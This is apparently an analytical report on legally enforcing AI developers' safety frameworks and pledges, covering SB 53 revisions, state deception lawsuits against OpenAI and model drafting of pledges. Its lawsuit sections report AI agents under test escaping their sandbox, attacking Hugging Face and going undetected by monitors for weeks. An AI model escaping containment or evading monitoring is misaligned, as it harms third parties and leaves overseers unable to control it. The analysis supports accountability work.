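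Later entries show how much justifications can vary in quality. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". This gives a reason for the change, but readers cannot tell from the entry whether the new threshold is stricter or more lenient.

In July, Anthropic justified its change to the research threshold much more clearly. It explained that if other factors cancelled out AI's contribution to research, progress might continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. Unlike the May entry, this explanation gives outsiders something to disagree with, though both would probably satisfy SB 53.

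OpenAI is a better test of the duty. On May 28, 2026, it published the Frontier Governance Framework, which lacks the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development of a model with Critical capability. The Preparedness Framework was probably OpenAI's SB 53 framework until then. If so, OpenAI arguably made a material modification that day and would have had until June 27 to publish a justification.

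OpenAI could reply that it had adopted a new framework and left the old one unchanged. That distinction would make the duty almost worthless, because any developer could avoid justifying a weaker text by giving it a new title. A court would probably treat replacing one SB 53 framework with another as a modification.

In the new document's introduction, OpenAI explains why it has two frameworks, but not why only the voluntary one includes the promise to halt. If OpenAI gave no fuller explanation elsewhere, the attorney general could plausibly argue that OpenAI had not justified the change. But he would first have to prove which document OpenAI was relying on before May 28.

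### Revision rules in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, contains almost the same rule. According to Pao and colleagues, it requires developers to review their frameworks annually and to publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. It also requires a transparency report by the time a model is deployed. The March example would therefore raise much the same question in New York, and a single late publication could lead to penalties in both states.

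Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), includes it in an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. The details of these laws can differ, however. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Anyone relying on the Illinois law should check its wording on revisions.

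*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, compares the three states' laws. It supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good reason to let developers revise their frameworks, but not to let them announce a weaker version after they have used it, since requiring them to publish first would not involve the state in any technical decisions.

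The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, seems to require more follow-up. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes some promises that apply only to the EU. One is to draw up and carry out a plan to fix the problem if OpenAI's yearly assessment finds that it has not followed the Code.

OpenAI also promises to update its safety report on a model covered by the AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". For its most capable models, it will consider every six months whether an update is necessary. SB 53 requires a report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. If OpenAI weakened the safeguards on a model already on sale, it might therefore have to reassess that model's risks for European regulators.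 California would require it only to publish the change to its framework, if that change was material.

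## State lawsuits that treat safety statements as deception

A developer can revise its framework to change its future obligations, but the revision doesn't affect whether its earlier public statements were true. State attorneys general can therefore sue for deception without showing that the company made a binding promise. They compare what the company said with what it was doing at the time.

Suppose a developer writes on June 1 that its monitors cover every internal test, when a fifth of its tests run without them, and deletes the sentence on June 10. If the sentence had been a contractual promise that the developer was free to amend, a customer might have no right to monitoring after June 10. But as a statement of fact, it was false for nine days, and deleting it only reduces the number of people who are misled. A sentence that was true when the developer wrote it can also become false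 if the developer changes its practice and leaves the sentence online.

A company that openly describes weak safeguards deceives nobody, however dangerous its models are. A company that makes a promise sincerely, changes its mind and announces the change usually isn't deceiving anyone either. A state would therefore struggle to show that Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause was deceptive unless it had evidence that Anthropic never meant to keep it.

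### The federal test for deception

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. It presumes that a claim is material if the company made it expressly or if it significantly concerns health or safety.

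The FTC judges a statement by its *net impression*, which is what a reasonable person would take from the statement as a whole. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), companies had mailed cheques, usually for $3.50, to small businesses and individuals. Under small print on the back, anyone who cashed the cheque agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet access. About 225,000 recipients cashed one, and fewer than 1% of them used the service. The Ninth Circuit held that the mailing was deceptive even though the small print was accurate.

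This means hedges protect a company less against state lawsuits than against lawsuits by investors. If a developer published a confident post about how it contains its models and added in a footnote that "monitoring may not extend to all research activity", most readers would still conclude that someone was watching the models.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and each word is a separate basis for a claim. To show that a practice is "fraudulent", the state only has to prove that members of the public were likely to be deceived, not that there was fraud in the ordinary sense. This test is close to the FTC's.

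The term "unlawful" lets the state treat a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition. "Unfair" can cover conduct that breaks no other law and deceives nobody. Courts disagree about how to define "unfair" in consumer cases, but many weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness.

### The assurances California is challenging

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. According to the Dominican Republic Post's *California files lawsuit against OpenAI alleging lack of proper safeguards* (2026), no other state had yet sued over the incident.

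California Attorney General Bonta's deception claim, unlike his public nuisance claim, depends on what OpenAI said. The introduction to his complaint describes several assurances that OpenAI allegedly gave the public. Bonta puts "strict control" and "constant oversight" in one sentence, but the table lists them separately because a court could test one more easily than the other. The right-hand column contains allegations, not findings.

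| Assurance, as Bonta describes it | How specific it is | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested its experimental models with "constant oversight" | High. One unsupervised session would contradict it | For weeks, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models breaking out and doing damage | Fairly high. An escape is an identifiable event, although OpenAI could say it never guaranteed there would be none | OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing |
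| It monitored its models robustly | Medium. A court can check whether monitoring took place, but "robust" has no fixed meaning | The late discovery of the attack revealed "alarming gaps" in monitoring |
| It kept its tests under "strict control" | Low, unless OpenAI explained what the controls were | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | Low for "appropriate", but higher for "throughout" | OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes the safeguards of its released models while training and experimenting |

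The last assurance is useful to Bonta because, if OpenAI told people it had safeguards at every stage but had none at one of them, it misstated a fact.

Bonta paraphrases OpenAI in this introduction, and much depends on OpenAI's exact words. "Constant oversight" would be very hard to defend if OpenAI had written it. If OpenAI had written only that it "closely monitors" its research, it could argue that nobody would take this to mean every minute of every test.

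Bonta does not have to prove whether OpenAI ignored the warning signs or missed them. The difference could decide a securities fraud case, but under the Unfair Competition Law it mainly affects the size of the penalty.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Breaking them would not be deceptive in itself, because the public had not seen them. But if an internal policy required a control that OpenAI had advertised, the company could hardly argue that the advertisement described only an aspiration.

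OpenAI's best defence may be that its assurances were not material to customers. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to draft emails probably doesn't choose it because of how OpenAI isolates unreleased research models. Bonta could reply that safety claims are normally presumed to matter, and that some customers plainly care about them. A bank that lets OpenAI's agents into its systems would want to know whether OpenAI can control them. Bonta's argument is stronger for business customers than for casual users, and evidence that OpenAI used these assurances in its sales material would help him.

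OpenAI has since made new statements that are easier to test. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) quotes the company as saying it is "creating more isolated sandboxes" and "restricting internet access". The company also says it is spending significantly more computing power on monitoring its models' reasoning. OpenAI's own records would show whether it had made each of these changes, although "significantly" leaves it some room to decide how large an increase counts.

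### Why Bonta may have left out SB 53

The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute but not SB 53. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes only those two claims. Bonta can still use a violation of SB 53 to show that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful" without making a separate SB 53 claim.

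The caption may omit SB 53 for several reasons. The law's ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that its assurances about research sandboxes concerned lesser dangers. OpenAI could also rely on the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but good faith is not a defence to a claim that the public was likely to be deceived.

A claim that OpenAI broke its SB 53 framework would also have been difficult, because by July that framework mostly promised "appropriate" mitigations. Bonta would need internal records to prove that OpenAI had skipped one of the few definite measures. If he obtains those records during the case, he can ask the judge to let him add an SB 53 claim.

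The remedies may also have mattered, because Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53 provides for a penalty but not for such an order, while the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute both allow one.

### A private lawsuit based on companies' candour

Four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under the same law four days earlier. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) relies heavily on the companies' own admissions. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

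Publicly describing a danger gives a company a good defence to a deception claim. It helps less against a claim that a practice is unfair, because the company can't easily say it didn't know about the danger. The nonprofits write that the companies "have been frank" about the risks, but still ask the court to stop them.

Since California voters changed the law in 2004, private claimants, unlike Attorney General Bonta, have had to show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter the practice it is suing over. A campaign group planning a similar lawsuit should therefore keep records of the time its staff spend responding to a company's misleading statements.

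### Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT

On June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's effects on its users. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida brought the deception claim under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, so the federal test for deception also applies.

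The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with material from OpenAI's web page on parental controls, followed by the paragraph "Not so." A phrase such as "Built with safety in mind" is hard to disprove on its own because it describes what the designers were thinking about. Next to a description of parental controls, it could also suggest to parents that the controls work.

Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not check users' ages and that children do not have to link their accounts to a parent's. Even when they do, the state says, OpenAI alerts parents only in "limited situations". A court could check these specific allegations. If true, they would contradict a claim that ChatGPT protects all teenagers by default, but not a claim that it offers parents some optional tools.

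The other statements Florida quotes vary widely in how easily they can be tested. OpenAI's line that safety is "core to our mission" is almost certainly puffery. Altman's description of ChatGPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" probably is too, although a doctorate is a recognised standard. OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks is much easier to test.

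Florida does not use its best evidence against that last claim. To argue that ChatGPT is unreliable, it cites invented legal cases, bad tax advice and a study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news. None of this concerns data science, and the study covered several companies' assistants. This evidence is more relevant to Florida's complaint about omissions, which is that OpenAI's advertisements show ChatGPT running farms and diagnosing faults in cars without disclosing that it makes mistakes.

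OpenAI can reply that ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes, but under the net impression rule, the warning may not be enough. The FTC has long maintained that a company can break the law by attracting customers with a misleading advertisement, even if they learn the truth before they pay.

Florida is also trying to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he directed or approved the deceptive conduct. It has disclaimed any federal claims, which should make it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

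Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, includes a simpler example. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports an allegation that some of the chatbots were labeled "psychologists" and "doctors". This example is simpler because a court can decide whether a chatbot is a doctor without a theory of AI safety.

### OpenAI's response so far

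As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether either lawsuit against OpenAI can go ahead. In California, a defendant normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's answer is not due before mid-December. Florida normally allows 20 days, so OpenAI has probably already filed an answer or a motion to dismiss there. The Florida court's records would show whether it has.

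OpenAI has said little publicly about the substance of the lawsuits. It did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about Florida's suit, according to Fortune (2026). After California sued, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the case "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office.

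This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, since other companies' agents have reportedly escaped control too, but it does not rebut the deception claim. If every lab knew that such models were hard to contain, OpenAI had more reason to be careful about saying its own were contained.

### How the penalties could add up

California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation, an injunction and *disgorgement*, which means giving up money made through the wrongdoing. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, a penalty its law reserves for wilful violations, but a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

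The maximum of $2,500 per violation is far below SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted the 80 incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the maximum would be $200,000. Because the deception claim concerns statements, Bonta could instead ask the court to count each time OpenAI published a misleading statement or each Californian who saw one. If 100,000 Californians had read a misleading page, counting each reader would bring the maximum to $250 million.

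California has won large penalties this way. *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) concerned marketing that played down the serious risks of surgical mesh implants for women. The trial judge counted individual brochures and other communications as violations and imposed $1,250 for each, about $344 million in total. The Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million. It removed the penalties for sales representatives' conversations with doctors because the state had not proved what the representatives said.

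OpenAI could rely on that last part of the ruling if Bonta cannot produce the company's exact assurances. Journalists and campaigners can help by keeping copies of advertisements, interviews and frameworks, and any evidence of how many people saw them.

Judges also have discretion over the size of the penalty and consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was. OpenAI would argue that a penalty for every reader of a blog post is out of proportion to the harm, particularly if few of those readers bought anything because of the post.

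### Free speech and *Kasky v. Nike*

OpenAI may also argue that the First Amendment protects its statements about AI safety because they are part of a public debate. Nike made this argument in California when Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued it under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Nike had responded to accusations that it used sweatshops by saying, in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors, that its suppliers' workers were paid fairly and protected from abuse. Kasky alleged that these statements were false.

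US law strongly protects political speech, even when it contains honest mistakes. It gives *commercial speech*, such as advertising, less protection, and none if the speech is misleading. The trial court and the Court of Appeal sided with Nike because its statements addressed a public controversy.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by four votes to three. Justice Joyce Kennard considered who was speaking, to whom and about what. Nike was a business addressing actual and potential customers, and it was making factual claims about its own operations to promote sales. Its statements were therefore commercial speech, even though they were also part of a public debate. Nike could still argue about globalisation, but it had to be truthful about its own factories.

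Justice Ming Chin, who had written the *Asmus* decision on job security two years earlier, dissented. He objected that the ruling handicapped one side of the debate, because Nike's critics could make mistakes that Nike could not. The US Supreme Court heard argument in the case but dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the question. Nike settled that September, agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories. No court ever decided whether Nike's statements were false, but Kennard's ruling remains the law in California.

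Under that ruling, OpenAI's statements to customers about its own sandboxes and monitors are probably commercial speech. A post urging Congress to regulate AI, or predicting that AI will cure diseases, is much better protected. A framework published under SB 53 is harder to classify because OpenAI could argue that it wrote the document to comply with the law rather than to promote sales. The state would then have to show that the company also used the framework to reassure customers.

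Chin's worry about silence had some basis. When Nike settled, it said it would not publish its 2002 corporate responsibility report because of the ruling. AI developers could react similarly and write fewer voluntary safety posts.

Developers can use a different free-speech argument against laws that require them to publish information, such as SB 53. They can argue that the state may not force them to speak. Elon Musk's xAI has made this argument against another California law, which requires summaries of the data used to train AI systems. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic complied with that law instead of suing. In March 2026, a federal judge criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" and refused to block the law while the case continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Even if xAI wins, its argument would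 do little to help OpenAI against Bonta's deception claim, because that claim concerns assurances that OpenAI allegedly chose to give.

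## How to word a demand so that it can be enforced

The lawsuits against OpenAI depend on assurances that the company worded itself. The campaigners, customers and officials who ask for the next pledge can sometimes influence its wording. If they ask for "robust outside testing", a company can agree immediately without changing what it does.

Vague pledges are also hard to check. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the principles that the first seven had affirmed in July 2023. The principles gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions. The companies averaged 53% overall but only 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. A zero meant the researchers found no public evidence, so some of those companies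 may have had good security. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.

### Six details to include

The table lists six details that a demand should contain, with an example of each and the defence it makes harder to use.

| Detail | Weak wording | Stronger wording | Defence it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Developers will..." | "Company A, and every company it controls, will..." | Someone else made the promise |
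| Act | "support evaluation" | "give Laboratory X access to the model for 20 working days" | The promise is puffery |
| Trigger | "where appropriate" | "before anyone outside Company A can use a new model" | The condition was never met |
| Measure | "robust safeguards" | "safeguards that stop at least 95% of the attacks in Laboratory X's test" | The company judged its safeguards good enough |
| Date | "in due course" | "from April 1, 2027" | The company still intends to do it |
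| Proof | None | "publish the laboratory's signed report by the day of release" | The claimant has no facts to support the complaint |

An enforceable demand names the actor, because joint declarations can leave it unclear who made the pledge. On November 9, 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration known as the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts ten companies among the signatories, including Sakana AI. The copy in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, without Sakana. Anyone who wanted to hold Sakana to the declaration would first have to establish that it had signed. A campaigner can avoid this problem by asking each company to publish the pledge on its own website.

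Many frontier frameworks use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", which are triggered only if the developer finds that a model has a dangerous capability. It is often unclear whether a model has one. Several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that further testing would show their models had crossed a threshold. A demand should therefore use the trigger "if Company A finds, or cannot rule out, that...". An event that everyone can see, such as the release of a model, is an even better trigger.

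A judge can dismiss a case before the claimant has seen any of the company's documents, so it matters whether outsiders can prove a breach without them. If a company has promised to publish a report by the day of release, anyone can check its website that day and, if the report is missing, say so in a complaint.

### Replacing "appropriate"

A campaigner can replace "appropriate" with a number, a fixed procedure or the decision of a named outsider.

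A demand for a specific number is the easiest to enforce, but the number can be badly chosen, as xAI's lenient limit on dishonesty was. Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular test without making it much safer. If nobody knows the right number yet, a campaigner can ask the company to choose one and publish it before testing begins. The company might choose a lenient number, but it could not loosen it after seeing the results.

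A fixed procedure, such as 20 working days of outside testing, is harder to manipulate in this way. But it only guarantees that the testers had time to find problems, and the company could still release the model whatever they found.

A pledge can cover dangers that its drafters didn't anticipate by making release depend on an outsider's decision. For example, a company could promise not to release a model until Laboratory X confirms in writing that the company has fixed every serious weakness the laboratory found. The word "serious" is vague, but this helps the company little because the laboratory decides what it means. This works only if the laboratory is independent, so the pledge should prevent the company from dismissing it after an unwelcome result or redacting its conclusions.

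The safest demand requires both a minimum test score and the testing laboratory's approval, so a company that has trained its model to pass the test still has to satisfy someone who can examine the model more closely.

Campaigners should also remove hedges such as "we believe" and "we aim". Even "will" can fail, because the court in the Wal-Mart case read "will undertake" as giving the company a right to inspect but no duty to do so. Writing "Company A has a duty to..." would prevent that reading.

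### Putting the pledge in the SB 53 framework

A campaigner should ask the company to put the pledge in its SB 53 framework, which the California Attorney General can enforce. The company could add one sentence: "This section is part of the framework that we publish under section 22757.12." This would prevent a repeat of the uncertainty over which OpenAI document was binding in February 2026.

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, so this will not work for every pledge. A company could reasonably say that a promise about parental controls belongs elsewhere, and the attorney general might struggle to enforce it under SB 53 even if the company included it.

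Companies will often refuse, since OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their more demanding promises in separate voluntary documents. A useful compromise is to ask the company to state in each system card whether it followed the voluntary policy when it developed that model. A false answer could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

### Asking for regular statements of fact

A promise about future models should come with a regular statement about past ones. For example, a company could publish the sentence "Laboratory X tested every model we deployed this quarter before we deployed it" every three months.

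Suppose a company deployed an untested model in February 2027, then stated on April 10 that it had tested every model before deployment. The company could face a deception claim, because it could not excuse a statement about past conduct as a forecast or correct it by amending its policy in May.

Along with the statement, the company should publish a list of each model's name, deployment date and test dates. Journalists could compare the list with the company's product announcements, and the laboratory would notice if the list included a test that never took place.

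The company's lawyers may want to add "to the best of our knowledge". A campaigner can accept this if the company also says what it checked, as in "according to our deployment records, which we reviewed on April 5". The statement would then be misleading if nobody had reviewed the records.

A company can avoid making a false statement by publishing nothing, and under the *Macquarie* decision, silence alone usually isn't securities fraud. The pledge should therefore require the company to publish the statement every quarter and list any exceptions. If the company missed a quarter, everyone would know it had broken its promise, although they might not know why.

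### What dated pledges achieved in the egg industry

Campaigns against battery cages offer some evidence that specific pledges work without lawsuits. Since the mid-2010s, animal welfare groups have persuaded hundreds of food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a particular year. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these groups, reported that companies fulfilled roughly nine in ten of the pledges due by the end of 2023. The share of American laying hens kept outside cages rose from about 12% in 2016 to about 40% in 2024.

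McDonald's promised in 2015 to use only cage-free eggs in its American restaurants within ten years, and reached the target about two years early. Walmart announced a similar goal for 2025 but made it depend on "available supply, affordability and customer demand". Walmart later said it was unlikely to reach the goal on time.

The difference in wording probably does not explain all of this. McDonald's chooses the eggs it cooks, whereas Walmart's customers choose between cartons at different prices. California and several other states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, which pushed producers to change. The nine-in-ten figure leaves out the many pledges due in 2025, including those of large American supermarkets, and relies heavily on the companies' own reports.

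Even so, the dates helped campaigners. They could list the companies whose deadlines had passed, ask each one what share of its eggs was cage-free, and protest against those that had fallen behind. They could not have made that list if the companies had promised only to "improve hen welfare where appropriate". But a cage is much easier to define than an adequate safeguard against biological weapons, so AI campaigners will find it harder to write an equally simple pledge.

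### Terms that limit later changes

A precise pledge is of little use if the company can quietly weaken it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what they had changed. About 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. For the eight revisions that developers explained, a reader could not have identified 64% of the material changes from the explanation. That share was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones.

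Google DeepMind defined one danger threshold as AI that substantially accelerated research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. It later removed the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu used language models for much of the classification and had no independent human check it. When changes the developer had hinted at were counted as identified, only 30% went completely unidentified. But Zhu found no sign that developers became more open after SB 53 began to require justifications. A company can explain why it changed its framework without saying what it changed, so Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change.

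A campaigner can ask a company to adopt such a rule now, along with four others. Here is one possible version:

1. **Notice.** "We will publish any change to this section, including to these terms, at least 60 days before it takes effect."
2. **Reasons.** "We will list every commitment that the change affects, say whether we are strengthening or weakening it, and explain why."
3. **Models in training.** "No change that weakens this section applies to a model that we began training before the change took effect, or to any model we build from it."
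4. **Outside consent.** "No change that weakens this section takes effect until Laboratory X has agreed to it in writing."
5. **Clarifications.** "We will not use a system card, blog post or other document to change or reinterpret this section."

The notice term also covers changes to itself, so the company cannot avoid the 60-day wait by deleting the term first. Since the wait would also delay improvements, the company could ask for an exception that lets it strengthen a safeguard immediately.

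The term on models in training stops a company from lowering a standard once it learns that its next model will fail. Outsiders cannot see when training begins, so the company should have to tell the laboratory the start date of each major training run. Otherwise, it could claim that almost any model began training after the change.

The consent term is the most powerful and the one companies are least likely to accept. They could fairly object that a laboratory might respond slowly, act unreasonably or lack expertise in the subject of the change. To limit delays, a campaigner could offer to let the change take effect if the laboratory has not replied within 30 days.

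The term on clarifications would stop a company from relying on a system card to explain what a disputed rule meant, as OpenAI did in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The company could still publish its interpretation, but could not rely on it until it had amended the framework. A court could still decide what the original words meant.

The attorney general could arguably enforce these terms if they were in an SB 53 framework. They would be much weaker in a voluntary policy, although a company that ignored its own notice period might still face a deception claim.

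Companies should also keep every old version online. Zhu found that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework includes an itemised log of its changes, but that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its website. Without those versions, readers cannot check whether the log is complete.

### What only a contract can secure

Laboratory X would need a contract with the company to gain a right to sue, because publishing the consent term would not give it one. In that contract, it would have to give the company something in return, such as its testing services. A contract can also provide for inspections by the other party, arbitration, a court order to carry out the promise and an agreed payment for each breach, none of which an outsider can get from a statement on a website.

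Business customers are the most obvious parties to such a contract, because they already pay the company. A large bank or hospital, or a government buying AI services, could ask the developer to add the five amendment terms to its agreement. A state attorney general may be able to offer something other than payment, as California's did by agreeing not to object to OpenAI's reorganisation.

A campaign group usually has nothing to sell, but it could sign a contract to settle a genuine lawsuit. It would then struggle to prove that a breach had cost it money, so the settlement should state what happens after a breach, for example that the company must pay for more outside testing. California courts generally enforce agreed payments between businesses unless they were unreasonable when the parties made the contract, so the amount should bear some relation to the likely harm.

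Garment unions secured a contract of this kind after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. The next month, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, began signing clothing brands to the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, promising to support independent inspections and to require their suppliers to repair, on a schedule, the hazards that inspectors found.

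Either side could take a dispute to a committee of brands and unions, then appeal to binding arbitration. The winner could ask a court in the losing party's home country to enforce the decision. Unlike the workers who sued Wal-Mart, the unions were parties to the agreement and could enforce it themselves.

In 2016, the unions used the clause against two brands, alleging that the brands had neither made their suppliers complete repairs on time nor helped make the repairs affordable. One brand settled in December 2017 on confidential terms. The other agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest for a fund to support workers. The arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken the agreement.

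These settlements are small for an agreement that covered about 1,600 factories, and $2.3 million would mean very little to a leading AI developer. But most of the money went towards making the factories safer, whereas damages in a securities case go to investors. By the time the original Accord ended in 2018, factories had corrected more than 80% of the hazards found in the first inspections. It is impossible to say how much the arbitration clause contributed, since the brands could also stop buying from a factory that refused to make repairs.

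The unions had agreed to keep the brands' names secret, so customers never learned which companies had settled. An AI safety agreement should require the parties to publish the result of any dispute, except for details that would create a security risk.

### Four drafts of a promise on outside testing

The Paris Call, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, has unusually weak wording on outside testing. Developers commit to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never used outside evaluators could say that its existing practice is not to use them.

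Parts of the declaration are firmer. Developers also commit to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use, although the copy on Government.nl includes no deadline. Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration for lacking effective means of enforcement.

A month later, the White House obtained more definite wording in an accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed with President Trump on September 29. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

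The September accord had no deadlines. On December 3, the White House announced that the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by December 31, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027.

It will be easy to tell in January whether each company has hired an auditor, but hiring one achieves little by itself. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have not agreed when the auditors must finish. The companies can also decide what their minimum standards require. Their wording on board oversight is weaker still. They "will aim" to have a committee meet by the end of January, so a company whose committee met in June could still say it had aimed for January.

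The four drafts below turn the Paris wording into a pledge that California could probably enforce. Company A and Laboratory X are imaginary.

**Draft 1** closely follows the Paris Call:

> Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, Company A supports the evaluation of its models by independent evaluators.

**Draft 2** adds a date and an act, as the White House did:

> Company A will hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models by March 31, 2027.

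**Draft 3** includes all six details:

> From April 1, 2027, Company A will not let anyone outside the company use a new model until Laboratory X has tested it for 20 working days and found that its safeguards stop at least 95% of the attacks in the laboratory's biological misuse test. Company A will publish the laboratory's signed report by the day of release.

**Draft 4** keeps that text and adds the following:

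> This section is part of our SB 53 framework. A "new model" is any model we offer under a new name or version number, including as a preview or for a single purpose such as coding. Each quarter, we will list every new model we released and the dates on which Laboratory X tested it. The five amendment terms above apply to this section.

Suppose Company A released a new coding model on June 1, 2027, without any outside testing. Under Draft 1, the company could say that testing a coding model for biological risks was not appropriate, and a judge would probably dismiss a claim that it had broken its promise. Under Draft 2, hiring an auditor in March would have been enough to keep the promise, even if the auditor had not started work.

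Draft 3 would be much harder for the company to evade, because anyone could see that it had released the model without a report. The company might still argue that a coding model was just a version of an existing model, much as xAI argued that its honesty limit did not apply to a coding model. It could also have deleted the pledge on May 31. Draft 4 would probably prevent both.

The table estimates how well Company A could use each of the main defences.

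| Defence | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puffery | Strong, because "supports" has no minimum | Weak for the hiring, strong for "monitor the safety" | Weak | Weak |
| Hedging | Strong, because the company judges what is appropriate | Weak for the hiring | Weak, because the laboratory applies the test | Weak |
| Illusory promise | Strong, because the company may choose to do nothing | Moderate, because it can keep the promise without any testing taking place | Moderate, because the company has not limited its power to withdraw | Weak, because it has limited that power |
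| Ambiguity | Strong, because almost every term is open to dispute | Strong, because "auditor" and "monitor" are undefined | Moderate, because "new model" is undefined | Weak, because it defines the term and rules out later reinterpretation |
| Revision | Hardly needed, because the company has promised so little | Strong | Strong | Weak for 60 days, and afterwards unless the laboratory consents |

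Draft 4 would still let Company A use a dangerous model internally for months, or make a large change to an existing model without giving it a new version number. A campaigner could extend the pledge to cover both situations, but testing every small update for 20 working days would be impractical. The laboratory could instead decide which updates are important enough to test.

The penalty under SB 53 would also be small, so a customer who wanted a stronger remedy would have to put Draft 4 in a contract.

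### Objections to specific pledges

Companies may refuse to make precise promises, or replace the ones they have with vaguer text. This is a serious objection, because SB 53 already encourages them to do so. If a campaign for Draft 4 led a company to withdraw a voluntary policy that it had been following, the public would be worse off.

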